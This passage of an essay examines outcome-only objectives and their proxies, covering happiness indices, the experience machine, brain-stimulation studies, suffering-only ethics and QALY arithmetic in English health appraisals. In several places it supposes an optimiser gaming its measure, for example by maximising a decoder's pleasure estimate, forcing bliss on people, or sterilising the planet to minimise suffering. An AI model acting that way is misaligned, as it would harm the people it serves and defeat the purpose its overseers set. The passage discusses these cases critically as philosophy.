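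Critics also complain that consequentialising is a gimmick, or that it reverses the explanation. W. D. Ross thought that breaking a promise is bad only because it is wrong, so its badness cannot be what makes it wrong. These objections matter in moral theory, but they make little difference to the behaviour of an optimiser, because two objectives that rank every option identically lead to the same choices.

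A more damaging problem is that the technique may fit any behaviour or moral theory, and so rule nothing out. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any history of behaviour is consistent with some utility function, because the function could rate that history above every other. So we can't tell whether a machine will deceive people just from knowing that it maximises a score over whole histories. Similarly, Brown welcomes the limits he finds because consequentialism would have no content if every moral theory could count as consequentialist.

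### Whether anyone can observe and specify the path

Once outcomes include their own history, both sides agree that the path to an outcome may count. The defender has kept the word "outcome" but accepted the critics' point about the residents. The two sides can still disagree about whether anyone can observe the path or describe the acceptable paths well enough.

It is often harder to observe how an outcome was reached than to observe the outcome itself. An inspector can see in an afternoon whether residents are calm. To find out whether they agreed to their drugs, the inspector needs records, which the staff write, or the residents' testimony, which a sedated person may be unable to give. Hospital records revealed falls that American nursing homes had not reported, but a conversation about consent leaves no similar independent record, so a home could corrupt a score for obtaining consent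 as well.

Specifying the path raises the same kind of problem as specifying happiness. A resident may sign a form she hasn't read, or agree because her son is impatient. If the objective counts signatures, an optimiser will collect them whether or not they reflect real consent. A designer who cannot define welfare shouldn't expect consent to be much easier to define, although consent has the advantage that the resident can object when the definition has missed something.

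### Happiness as a goal of government

National happiness indices are a practical test of whether a better measure would be enough. The economist Richard Layard, who wants happiness to be the goal of policy, argues that principles such as freedom offer little help with public choices like how to treat criminals or reduce traffic, and that only an overarching objective can settle them. *Political economy of happiness* (Frey and Gallus, 2013) names Bhutan, France, Britain, the United States and China among the countries whose governments have taken up happiness for policy purposes.

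Frey and Gallus accept that life-satisfaction surveys are reliable as long as nothing depends on the results. Once an index becomes the official goal, they expect a "performance paradox", in which focusing on the indicator destroys the information that made it useful. This is Goodhart's law applied to happiness, and they expect both citizens and governments to contribute to it.

In *Subjective Well-Being and Policy* (2013), Frey and Gallus argue that citizens will answer happiness surveys strategically. A left-wing voter under a right-wing government has a reason to claim to be less happy than she is, and a supporter of the government has a reason to exaggerate her happiness. Lying has almost no downside, and nobody can check the answers. Frey and Gallus do not predict whether the index would end up too high or too low, because that depends on the size of each group and how much it distorts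 its answers. Frey and Stutzer add that if unhappy regions received more public money, their residents would have a reason to report misery.

There is some reason to doubt the strength of these predictions, because one answer among thousands hardly moves a national average, so an individual gains little from lying. Lying would also be difficult to detect. Frey and Stutzer cite a study of ten European countries in which a ten-point rise in unemployment reduced the probability of high life satisfaction by 13.4 percentage points among left-wing people and 5.6 among right-wing people. They treat the difference as evidence of what each group cares about. If the index were a political target, an analyst would struggle to tell sincere differences from strategic ones.

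Governments have much more to gain. The table compares the manipulations these economists predict for a happiness index with the cases they document for other statistics.

| Route | Predicted for a happiness index | Documented for other statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupting the measure | Survey people in spring or on Valentine's Day, delete low scores as "outliers", or adopt a more flattering index | Greece misreported its deficit and debt; Argentina's official inflation rate was 9.7 percent when the real one was reportedly close to 24 percent |
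| Changing the person | Use propaganda, lower people's aspirations or hand out a happiness pill | None |
| Changing who is counted | Leave out prisoners, immigrants or the mentally ill, and include tourists | Britain changed its unemployment count repeatedly in the 1980s, nearly always in a way that lowered the total |

The British case shows that a government can lower its unemployment figure with little outright lying. Britain began to count people as unemployed only if they were registered to claim benefits. Each later reform that restricted access to benefits automatically reduced official unemployment, whether or not anyone had found a job.

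These cases make the predictions credible because they show elected governments altering figures that had become politically important, but they aren't evidence about happiness indices. Frey and Gallus expect happiness data to fare worse, since voters would concentrate on one number and no observable price or quantity lies behind it. The lack of an observable price or quantity is a persuasive reason. The concern about voters assumes a country where they judge their government by the happiness index alone, and actual commitments have been more modest. When Frey and Stutzer reviewed them in 2011, Britain, Canada and Australia had committed to producing national measures of wellbeing that would supplement national income figures.

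Supporters of wellbeing policy can accept much of this criticism and still defend their programme, partly with remedies the critics suggest. An independent body could run the survey, much as an independent central bank sets interest rates. This would remove the easiest opportunities for fraud. However, Frey and Gallus observe that existing statistics offices often come under heavy government pressure, and Frey and Stutzer say the effectiveness of such safeguards "remains to be tested". Independence also would not stop respondents from answering strategically. To address this, Frey and Stutzer suggest in-depth interviews and keeping surveys separate from particular policy decisions.

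Using many indicators is another defence. Frey and Gallus argue that politicians would find it hard to manipulate income, unemployment, inflation and happiness figures all at once, and that observers could spot a distortion more easily by comparing them. Happiness surveys are also cheap, so a university or newspaper could repeat one that looked rigged. But a government could just as easily replace a cheap survey with one that suits it, and with a long list of indicators, ministers can always talk about the ones that rose.

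Officials can also use wellbeing data without making an index the target. Frey and Stutzer favour estimating how much airport noise or air pollution reduces life satisfaction, then using the result to value a quieter or cleaner environment. They see no reason for people to answer strategically as long as the survey isn't linked to a specific policy goal. Using WELLBYs to appraise individual projects is similar, but residents would have more reason to answer strategically if they learned that their answers could decide whether a road went past their houses.

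Frey argued again in *Happiness Maximization by the Government* (2018) that governments should not be asked to maximise happiness. Most of his case concerns dishonest measurement, so it supports the view that the measure is at fault, because a government that could not distort the index would have to improve people's lives to raise it. The happiness pill is a different problem, because if it worked, an independent office with a perfect survey would record the increase accurately. Frey and Stutzer argue that calculating what maximises happiness cannot settle whether to allow the pill, and that citizens should decide such questions when they agree on their basic political rules. Someone who thinks a better measure is enough has to explain what the pill would leave out. They could answer freedom or responsibility, but a hedonist can deny that anything is missing.

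## The hedonist reply that engineered pleasure is no failure

A committed hedonist thinks the happiness pill leaves out nothing of value. If pleasure is what makes a life go well, then an optimiser that produced a world of people in stimulated bliss would have succeeded. On this view, freedom, friendship and knowledge matter only because they usually bring pleasure, so someone who has the pleasure without them is no worse off.

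In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble bases hedonism on an "experience requirement", on which something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects what that being experiences. Suppose two women lead lives that feel identical, but one has a husband who secretly despises her. If the requirement is right, neither woman is better off. Many people find this hard to accept, but a hedonist can ask when the deceived woman is harmed, since no moment of her life feels any worse.

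Hedonists can also explain why stimulated bliss repels people. We may doubt that the machine would work, or dislike giving up the life we know, but neither reaction is evidence about how good the new life would be. Researchers have tested some of these psychological explanations.

### What the rats showed

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a lever. *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015) credits them with having "brought pleasure into the brain". According to a Macmillan textbook illustration, *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, some of Olds's rats pressed the lever for 24 hours without rest, up to 5,000 times an hour.

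In some later experiments rats neglected food for stimulation, which made such pleasure seem dangerous, but Fekete concludes that whether they did so depended on how the experimenters arranged their choices. As Fekete recounts, Routtenberg and Lindy reported in 1965 that rats neglected food during restricted daily sessions. In 1981 Frank and colleagues gave rats that had deprived themselves in this way continuous access to both food and stimulation, and they stopped depriving themselves. Presumably a rat that can return to the lever at any time gives up little by stopping to eat.

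The 1981 result helps the hedonist because it suggests that direct stimulation need not destroy an animal's interest in staying alive, but it doesn't show that the rats enjoyed the current. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes "wanting", the pull towards a reward, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes much as human babies do, so researchers can look for signs of liking without relying on how hard the animal works. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, stop seeking food but still react to sugar this way. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein found that electrical stimulation could make rats eat more without showing more signs of enjoying the food.

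A rat might press a lever thousands of times an hour because each pulse of brain stimulation makes it want the next, like the users of Parfit's imaginary drug, who crave it but get no pleasure from it. Olds's rats may have felt pleasure as well, but we can't tell from the lever-pressing. An optimiser that used lever-pressing to measure pleasure could fill the world with craving that brings no pleasure, and a hedonist would also call that a failure.

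### The experience machine as an argument

The philosopher Robert Nozick avoided this uncertainty by stipulating that the pleasure is real. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017) quotes his 1974 version, in which you float in a tank while neuropsychologists stimulate your brain so that you think and feel you are writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose the experiences in advance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* prefers his 1989 version, in which you enter for life and forget having done so. Friendly aliens provide machines for everyone, so you needn't stay outside to help others.

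Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug into the experience machine. One of his reasons, quoted in *Happiness, Psychology, and Degrees of Realism*, is that we want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has been in the tank for a long time is "an indeterminate blob", neither courageous nor kind.

One argument from the refusals is that contact with reality is good for people because most reasonable people value it. That doesn't follow, just as it doesn't follow from most people valuing wealth that everyone ought to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds it more convincing to argue that many people care about reality for its own sake, and that the best explanation is that reality is good for them in itself. If so, pleasure is not the only thing that makes a life go well, and hedonism is false. This second argument fails if something else explains the refusals better.

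### What people choose in surveys

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) asked first-year marketing and philosophy students to choose between Nozick's machine and reality, and 66 of 79 preferred reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused the machine ignored a condition of the example, for instance by worrying that it would break down. Without them, refusals would still outnumber acceptances by more than three to one.

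Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice in 2010. He told students that they had been living in a machine all along and asked whether they wanted to unplug. He told some nothing about their real lives, some that they were in a maximum security prison, and others that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he explained the results by saying that people value their status quo even if it is entirely virtual. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds risk aversion as a possible influence.

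Weijers then tried to remove the status quo altogether. A stranger called Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Respondents decide what would be best for him. Rowland changed the example so that both lives were equally happy. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018), American adults recruited online made the choice for themselves, and a second group was also told that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own.

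| Choice | Respondents | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's machine or ordinary life | 79 | 84% |
| De Brigard: stay in the machine or wake in prison | 24 | 13% |
| De Brigard: stay or wake to an unknown life | 24 | 54% |
| De Brigard: stay or wake as a rich artist | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers: Boris, with the machine more enjoyable | 77 | 45% |
| Rowland: Boris, with both lives equally happy | 81 | 90% |
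| Weijers: the respondent's own choice | 140 | 58% |
| Weijers: the same, with family and friends in machines | 101 | 32% |

The reversed choice suggests that people favour whatever life they already have. But De Brigard's groups were very small, and the gap between 54 and 50 percent amounts to one student. Rowland also points out that the reversal only moves the bias, because the machine is now the status quo. Unplugging might also mean losing everyone you know, a reason to stay that has nothing to do with pleasure or habit.

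Rowland objects that the machine in the first Boris survey offered far more enjoyment, so someone who thinks reality is good in itself but pleasure matters more could choose the machine without being a hedonist. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose reality. Respondents could not answer that the choice made no difference, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a severe flaw. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 wrote that the choice didn't matter, and that most explained why reality matters in itself. A hedonist has a better answer, known as the freebie problem. Boris loses no pleasure by choosing reality, so even someone who is almost certain that hedonism is true should choose reality in case hedonism is false.

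The two newest results pose a problem for Nozick's argument. Two-thirds of respondents preferred the machine when their family and friends had gone and they would have no contact with them under either option. Much of what people want from reality may be contact with particular people.

All these machines offer adventures, conversations and apparent achievements as well as pleasure, whereas a permanently active electrode offers only pleasure. Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, therefore proposed a machine that gives pleasure and nothing else, and found that people widely rejected it. By contrast, when Hindriks and Douven replaced Nozick's machine with a pill that leaves its users in touch with the world, the share choosing pleasure rose from 29 to 53 percent. The surveys weaken the claim that Nozick refuted hedonism, but they give little support to a world of electrodes.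 A hedonist may answer that popular opinion can't settle what is good for people, but then hedonists can't cite the majority who chose the machine for Boris as evidence either.

### Choosing bliss and having it imposed

Even if the machine would be best for someone, it doesn't follow that anyone else may connect her to it, because hedonism about welfare doesn't settle what people may do to one another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a utilitarian who wanted to maximise everyone's pleasure would usually have a moral reason to stay out of the machine, since she could do more good by persuading two other people to enter.

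An objective that judges only outcomes doesn't separate whether bliss is good for someone from whether others may force it on her. If a care home were scored only on pleasure, and staff forced a resident into a pleasure machine, her distress would lower the score slightly, but years of bliss would soon make up for it. A hedonist who thinks this is wrong needs a further principle, such as a right to refuse, or a prediction that people with the power to impose bliss would abuse it. The prediction gives less protection as the optimiser becomes more reliable. Critics of outcome-only objectives therefore still have a case against forced bliss even if hedonism is true.

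Consent can distinguish a welcome change from an unwelcome one only if people are asked beforehand. Tomasik (2014) argues that people refuse an experience machine because, by their present values, it would leave too much undone, such as caring for their children or making real art. Once inside, they would believe that all was well and wouldn't mind, so asking them then would not reveal their earlier objection.

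Fekete defends an adult's freedom both to alter her own mind and to refuse alteration, and calls imposing an approved mental life on people "a form of mind control". Perfectly predicting her preferences wouldn't give anyone authority over her life. But pressure can make a choice less free even without force. If rivals at work buy better concentration or emotional resilience, someone who refuses may lose her career. Children can't make the choice at all. Parents might have a child made unusually compliant, and Fekete argues that neither their good intentions nor the child's later approval would show that the change was good for her.

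### Objectives that only reduce suffering

The hedonist's defence is harder to apply when the objective gives no credit for pleasure. Smart's ruler, who kills everyone painlessly, produces no bliss. *Negative Utilitarianism* extends the problem to single deaths. If only suffering counts, a painless murder benefits its victim, and a government could allow infants to be killed as long as it kept order. Smart thinks Popper's separate rule against tyranny doesn't help much, because the reason to resist even benevolent tyrants is the misery they cause in the long run, and no one would be left to suffer after the ruler had killed everyone.

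The best-developed reply, from Knutsson's *The world destruction argument* (2019), is that traditional utilitarians, who count pleasure as well as suffering, can't use Smart's example as a reason to prefer their own theory, because that theory can also require killing everyone. Suppose ten people each have 8 units of pleasure and 3 of suffering, and any killing is painless.

| Option | Pleasure | Suffering | Score if only suffering counts | Score if both count |
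|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the ten alive | 80 | 30 | −30 | 50 |
| Kill them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill them and create twenty similar people | 160 | 60 | −60 | 100 |

The first objective selects killing, and the second selects killing with replacement. Knutsson finds the second worse because killing to prevent harm is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots an attacker. The comparison is strained, since most of the people Smart's ruler kills are neither in agony nor attacking anyone. But the parallel between the two objectives holds, and at least one critic of the suffering-only view, Johan Gustafsson, accepts it. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson’s “Against Negative Utilitarianism”* quotes his concession that the common objections "have little force" for choosing between the two theories. Gustafsson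 then proposed new counterexamples, and the reply argues that these have parallels too.

Another defence is that killing everyone would rarely minimise suffering in practice. Knutsson notes that human extinction would leave more room for wild animals, many of which suffer, and that even if all sentient life on Earth died, creatures able to suffer could evolve again. These facts might restrain a human ruler, but they would not restrain an optimiser that could sterilise the planet permanently.

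Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, instead proposes a revised theory that aims to reduce the frustration of needs, including the need not to suffer and the need not to have one's autonomy "dwarfed". When helping some people would frustrate the needs of others, the theory leaves the case to a fuller ethical analysis. This avoids an automatic duty to end all life, but someone would still have to supply that analysis to an optimiser.

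Hedonism about welfare does not justify either kind of killing in the table. A hedonist can say that the woman in the machine now has a better life. But the killings raise the score only by changing who is counted, so none of the ten people gains anything.

### Who sets the target of a brain stimulator

Closed-loop brain stimulation would make some of these choices engineering decisions. A closed-loop device records brain activity, estimates the person's state, stimulates the brain, then records again and adjusts. Somebody has to decide which signals it measures, how to weight them and when it should stop. Fekete, chief science officer of a company that measures and models neural activity, warns that a business may prefer stimulation that keeps customers coming back over the kind that satisfies them and lets them leave.

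The device can only estimate pleasure, so making pleasure itself the target, as a hedonist might, may not solve the problem. The estimate comes from a decoder that has learned how brain signals relate to what people report or do. Stimulation can change those relationships, so a decoder that was accurate when the device only recorded signals may be wrong once it starts stimulating. Fekete also points out that two patterns of brain activity can produce the same score on a memory test even though one accompanies delight and the other dread. A controller that maximises the decoder's estimate of pleasure might produce real pleasure, Berridge's wanting without liking, or some other state that the decoder misclassifies as pleasure.

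A hedonist can reasonably deny that changing a person was a failure if her pleasure is real and she chose it. But if the device has raised only its estimate of her pleasure, it has failed by the hedonist's own standard, however content she appears. Fekete would let her responses keep correcting what the device aims for, and would always stop if she refused. Hedonists also have reason to accept that rule, because her refusal may be the only sign that the device is recording dread as delight.

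## Health measured in quality-adjusted life years

Health services have to compare millions of people and can't afford every treatment that would help one of them, so many score treatments in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). The score doesn't depend on how a gain comes about, so a service that only maximised QALYs would have an outcome-only objective. England's health service considers more than QALYs, but the score influences which drugs its patients can get, and some real decisions have had perverse results.

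### How a QALY is built

One QALY is one year of life in full health. A year in worse health is weighted lower, on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is dead. Ten years at a weight of 0.7 make 7 QALYs.

In Britain the weights usually come from the EQ-5D, a questionnaire on which patients rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The older version has three severity levels for each, giving 3⁵, or 243, possible health states, and the newer one has five, giving 3,125.

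Researchers turn these states into numbers by interviewing members of the public using the time trade-off method. An interviewer might ask someone to imagine ten years in severe pain followed by death, then offer her fewer years in full health instead. If she finds seven healthy years exactly as good as the ten painful ones, her weight for the state is 7/10.

Some people answer that they would rather die at once than spend any time in a particular state. The interviewer then needs to give them some healthy years to trade. Schneider (2021), in *The QALY is ableist*, gives the example of someone who is indifferent between five years in full health and a longer life, made up of ten years in full health followed by ten in state j. Her answer implies that

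5 × 1 = (10 × 1) + (10 × j)

so j = −0.5. She would give up five healthy years to avoid the ten in state j, which makes it a state worse than dead. In the version of the task used for *Estimating an EQ-5D-3L Value Set for Romania Using Time Trade-Off*, the weight is (x − 10)/10, where x is the number of healthy years the person accepts in place of the longer life. Since x can't fall below zero, no answer can produce a weight below −1, however terrible the person thinks the state is.

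Nobody can value hundreds of health states in one interview, so researchers use a statistical model to estimate the public's average weight for each state from a sample of answers. Economists call the resulting list a value set.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on what to fund, compares a treatment's extra cost with its extra QALYs. A drug that costs £30,000 more than the current treatment and adds 1.5 QALYs costs £20,000 per QALY. NICE's usual threshold was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY until 2026, when it rose to £25,000 to £35,000.

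### The value set of 2026

For more than two decades NICE relied on a value set from interviews in the early 1990s. To replace it, Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan interviewed a representative sample of 1,200 adults about 102 of the health states in the newer questionnaire (*A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, 2026). Each person valued ten states. In the new set, the worst state has a weight of −0.567, close to the old set's −0.594 (ISPOR's plain-language summary, *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*). NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new set (Lamb, *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, 2026, written for the British drug industry's trade body).

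The two sets have similar highest and lowest weights but differ in between. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) reports that the average weight across all states rose from 0.137 in the old set to 0.322 in the new one. In the old set, 84 of the 243 states (34.6 percent) had negative weights. One reason is that its model subtracted an extra 0.269 from the weight of any state that included an extreme problem, as 211 of the states do.

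The new set has far fewer negative weights. If its weights followed a bell curve with the average and spread that Biz and colleagues report, about 13 percent of its states would fall below zero. This is only an estimate, but the same method gives 33 percent for the old set, close to the true figure. The share depends heavily on how researchers collect and model the answers. In an earlier set for England, only 5.1 percent of states were worse than dead (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2017, *Valuing health-related quality of life*), but NICE declined to use that set because of concerns about its data and modelling.

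Few people are in such states at any one time. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, found that 1.5 percent of adults scored below zero on the old set in a 2014 survey, and 1.2 percent on the new set in a 2017 survey. Cheng and Li (2026), in *Contemporary EQ-5D-5L reference values for adults in Scotland*, found that 1.7 percent of an online panel scored below zero. The English surveys covered only private households, not care homes, so the true English figures are probably higher.

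### The QALY trap

A problem arises even when every weight is positive. Mott, Schirrmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling Spillover Effects on Informal Carers*, restate a dilemma that Peter Ubel and colleagues called the QALY trap. Suppose two people will die without treatment. With treatment, one would return to full health, while the other would still have a chronic disease with a weight of 0.3. A year of life produces 1 QALY for the first and 0.3 for the second, so a service that maximises QALYs will save the healthier person if it can save only one.

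Many people find this unfair and would count both years as 1. But suppose a new treatment saves the second person and also cures her disease. Her year in full health counts as 1, the same as a year in which she survives uncured, so the cure adds no value. To give the cure any value, the service would have to count her uncured year as less than 1, and therefore less than the other person's year.

The dilemma follows from the arithmetic of the scale. An extra year of life in a state with weight w is worth w, and curing that state for a year is worth 1 − w. The two values always add up to 1, so raising the value of extending sick people's lives lowers the value of curing them.

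Biz and colleagues recalculated 39 past NICE decisions with the new value set, whose weights are mostly higher. The cost per QALY fell by an average of 11.1 percent for cancer drugs, which mainly extend life, and rose by an average of 61.4 percent for non-cancer treatments that improve life without extending it. The treatments and the patients' health were the same in both calculations. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) lists treatments for migraine, ulcerative colitis and eczema among those disadvantaged by the change, and accepts that it could harm some people with chronic and disabling conditions.

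Neither set of priorities defeats the purpose of a health service, so the QALY trap isn't a degenerate solution in itself. Mott and colleagues add that the trap rarely matters within one appraisal, because NICE compares treatments for the same disease. It matters more when a single threshold applies to every disease, since drugs that prolong the lives of very ill people then must cost less to meet it.

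### Extra years that count as a loss

Negative weights lead to a stranger result. Schneider imagines a patient called Alice, whose disease gives her a weight of −0.1. The current treatment will keep her alive for ten years. A new one would keep her alive for twenty, with the same quality of life and at the same cost. Its effect in QALYs is

(20 × −0.1) − (10 × −0.1) = −1

so ten more years of life count as a loss of one QALY. With a threshold of £20,000, the new treatment would have to save more than £20,000 before it counted as good value, even if Alice were desperate to have it. Like Smart's ruler, a strict QALY maximiser would have a reason to prefer Alice's earlier death, although nobody who gave the interviews need have wanted that.

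NICE judges treatments for groups of patients, which makes the negative weight harder to notice. Suppose Bob and Claire have the same disease as Alice, with weights of 0.2 and 0.4. A treatment gives each patient ten more years and costs an extra £38,000 per person.

| Patients in the group | Average weight | QALYs gained per patient | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob and Claire | 0.300 | 3.00 | £12,667 |
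| Bob, Claire and Alice, with Alice counted as 0 | 0.200 | 2.00 | £19,000 |
| Bob, Claire and Alice, with Alice counted as −0.1 | 0.167 | 1.67 | £22,800 |

With Alice in the group, the treatment costs more than £20,000 per QALY, so Bob and Claire do not get it either. Her negative weight accounts for less than half of the increase. Counting her extra years as worth nothing would raise the cost to £19,000, and the negative weight adds the last £3,800. Schneider accepts that a service may decline to pay more to save Alice if the money would do more good elsewhere, and objects only to treating her survival as a harm. At a threshold of £25,000 the treatment would pass, but her survival would still count against it. If the service could choose its patients, it would get the highest score by treating Bob and Claire and excluding Alice. Changing who is counted is a familiar way to raise a score.

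Companies and researchers usually publish average weights, which makes it hard to tell how often this affects real decisions. Schneider found one clear case in NICE's 2019 appraisal of nusinersen, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease spinal muscular atrophy. For one group of patients, four of the model's seven living states had negative weights, so longer survival in those states lowered the drug's score. Schneider also cites a study of 2,073 people waiting for hip replacements. Their median weight was positive, at 0.36, even though 18.9 percent of them were in states with negative weights.

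The same arithmetic could be used to support assisted dying. If a patient with a weight of −0.4 expects to live for six months, dying now adds 0.2 QALYs to the total, and the money saved on her care can buy more QALYs for other people. If she has asked to die because she thinks those months would be worse than nothing, the 0.2 may reflect a real benefit to her. But the total rises by the same amount if she wants to live. Schneider doesn't deny that some people's lives are worse than death for them, and defends their right to refuse treatment, but a QALY total doesn't record whether they have refused it.

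### Whose preferences the weights record

Supporters of the QALY can reply that the weights come from the public, which pays for the health service and will need it one day, and not from an economist's opinion about whose life is worth living. NICE requires a representative sample and a method that makes people choose between alternatives, and the 2026 study met both conditions.

Using the public's weights also makes it harder to raise the score by changing patients' attitudes instead of their health. A patient who has adapted to being unable to walk will still report on the questionnaire that she can't walk, and her adaptation doesn't change the weight the public gives to that answer. A service therefore gains less by lowering patients' expectations than it would if it maximised satisfaction.

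The difficulty is that the interviews ask participants to imagine their own lives in a given state, not to decide how to divide a budget. Schneider points out that someone who would rather be dead than confined to bed has not recommended withholding treatment from other people who are. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the health economics research organisation OHE, gives evidence that the two questions can get different answers. When researchers ask what the health system should do for people near the end of life, many people put better quality of life ahead of longer survival, but the new value set, built from questions about participants' own lives, favours longer survival.

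Healthy people may also misjudge what illness is like, because they think of what they would lose and overlook what would stay the same. Schneider's main evidence comes from Sweden, where Burström and colleagues asked roughly 45,000 people to value their own current health. In the resulting value set, even the worst health state has a positive weight, 0.34.

Some of the gap between 0.34 and the British figure of −0.594 may have other causes. Value sets differ greatly between countries, with 2 percent of states rated worse than dead in Zimbabwe's and 60 percent in Singapore's. People in the worst states are also the least able to complete a survey, so respondents to the Swedish study were probably coping better than others in those states. Even so, it would be surprising if nearly a fifth of the people waiting for new hips thought they would be better off dead, and Schneider writes that patients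 in such states usually consider their lives well worth living.

Some critics discount patients' answers because illness can lower people's expectations or lead them into denial. Schneider thinks this is a fair reason to doubt patients' high ratings of their health, but a poor reason to tell someone who values her life that she would be better off dead. That seems right, so the public's weights may be good enough for comparing two treatments for the same symptoms but still be the wrong basis for deciding that a patient's survival is a loss.

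### Repairing the weights

Several changes would stop extra years from counting as a loss. The simplest is to raise every negative weight to zero. Another is to use patients' own weights, as in Sweden. A third, called equal value of life, counts every added year as 1, whatever the patient's health. A fourth, called health years in total, also counts every added year as 1, then adds any change in quality of life during that year.

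The table applies each rule to someone in the worst state the questionnaire can describe, with full health counted as 1 throughout.

| Scoring rule | One extra year, not cured | One extra year, cured | Cured for a year, no extra life |
|---|---|---|---|
| QALYs with the 2026 weights | −0.567 | 1 | 1.567 |
| Negative weights raised to zero | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Swedish patients' weights | 0.34 | 1 | 0.66 |
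| Equal value of life | 1 | 1 | 1.567 |
| Health years in total | 1 | 2.567 | 1.567 |

Raising negative weights to zero would have saved the treatment for Alice, Bob and Claire. But it would disadvantage people whose suffering a treatment could relieve without extending their lives. A drug that lifted someone from −0.567 to −0.1 would count as no improvement, although it might be the most valuable drug that person ever took. Schneider acknowledges that negative weights give such patients an advantage, and mainly wants to stop using those weights to value extra survival.

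This narrower rule avoids the loss but makes the score inconsistent, because whether relief counts depends on which comparison the analyst makes. Suppose one drug gives a dying patient an extra year at a weight of −0.5, and a better drug gives the same year at −0.1. The better drug scores 0.4 when compared with the first, but both score 0 when compared with no treatment, because the rule counts an added year with a negative weight as 0.

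Patients' weights are consistent, but they more than halve the value of curing the worst state, from 1.567 to 0.66. They would probably affect treatments for pain or disability in a similar way to the 2026 value set, but more strongly. They also make it easier than the public's weights do for a service to raise its score by persuading patients to be content with less.

Equal value of life falls into the QALY trap because it scores an extra year as 1 with or without the cure, so the cure adds nothing to that year's score. It also invites the opposite kind of degenerate solution, in which a service could collect a full point for every year it kept an unconscious patient on a ventilator. The service would have no reason to prefer a drug that leaves people well over one that extends life equally but leaves them in agony.

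Health years in total avoids the trap, because the cure now adds 1.567. But it assigns 2.567 to saving and curing a very sick person for a year and only 1 to saving a healthy person, even though both spend that year in full health. Some people would welcome this priority for the sick, but it is hard to explain why the same healthy year should count more than twice as much for one of them, and the total no longer counts years in full health. Schneider notes that researchers or officials would be imposing this rule, or equal value of life, on top of the public's weights.

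Schneider suggests that changing whom or what researchers ask may be more attractive than adding a rule afterwards, but doesn't recommend a particular replacement. One possibility is the person trade-off, in which participants choose between helping two groups that differ in size and health. This is closer to the decision a health service faces. Schneider expects this method to produce much higher weights, probably none of them negative. Higher weights would again favour longer life over relief, but this time because people had been asked about that choice.

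### The carer QALY trap

A separate problem arises when the score includes the relatives who look after patients. Leaving them out would ignore a real benefit when a treatment makes their lives easier, but Mott and colleagues show that including them can make a patient's death count as a gain.

In their example, a patient with a quality weight of 0.05 will live for one year on the standard treatment and two on a new one. Caring for the patient lowers a relative's quality of life by 0.10. The extra year adds 0.05 QALYs for the patient and takes 0.10 from the carer, a net loss of 0.05, so the treatment would fail the test even if it were free. Nobody in the example is in a state worse than dead, so raising negative weights to zero wouldn't help. The measures called equal value of life and health years in total would help, because both count the patient's extra year as 1, which outweighs the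 carer's loss. Mott and colleagues suggest using them to supplement QALYs, but they have the drawbacks already described.

Mott and colleagues report that this happened in two NICE appraisals of drugs for spinal muscular atrophy, TA588 on nusinersen and TA755 on risdiplam. The most severe common form of the disease affects infants, whose parents usually provide the care. Counting the parents reduced the QALYs gained from each drug, which contributed to the finding that neither was cost-effective. In TA588, patient experts called it "perverse" to imply that a baby's earlier death would be best for its parents. Roche, which makes risdiplam, funded the paper's research, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

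The paper doesn't attribute the result to a calculation error, since the parents' quality of life may well have been lower. It argues instead that parents value the drug for more than its effect on their own health, and would be unlikely to want a child to go without it for their sake. Someone who blames the measure could object that it leaves out love and grief, while a critic of outcome-only objectives could object that a parent's tiredness should never count in favour of a child's death, even if it is measured accurately.

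Pennington, Davis and Cranmer (2025), in *Caring for and Caring about in Economic Evaluation*, try to improve the measure. The usual method in NICE appraisals subtracts the carer's loss in quality of life for as long as the patient lives. The loss disappears when the patient dies, as if the carer felt no grief. Another method adds the carer's whole quality of life while the patient is alive, then drops it to zero when the patient dies, as if the carer had died too. In their examples of spinal muscular atrophy and Duchenne muscular dystrophy, the new treatment counted as a loss for carers under the first method and a large gain under the second. A company that submits its own model has an obvious reason to prefer the second method, and could corrupt the measure by choosing it, without falsifying any data.

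Their alternative separates caring about someone from caring for them. They take from an earlier British study the finding that a relative's quality of life rises by about 0.123 for each full point of improvement in the patient's. In Mott and colleagues' example, with full health as the reference point, the calculation has three steps:

1. The patient is 0.95 below full health, so worry about the patient should lower the carer's quality of life by 0.123 × 0.95, or about 0.117.
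2. The carer's measured loss is only 0.10, so the work of caring must have an effect of about +0.017.
3. The patient's being alive at a weight of 0.05 benefits the carer by 0.123 × 0.05, or about 0.006.

With the last two figures, the carer gains 0.023, and the extra year is worth 0.073 instead of −0.05. Pennington and colleagues also found a small gain for carers in all three of their case studies.

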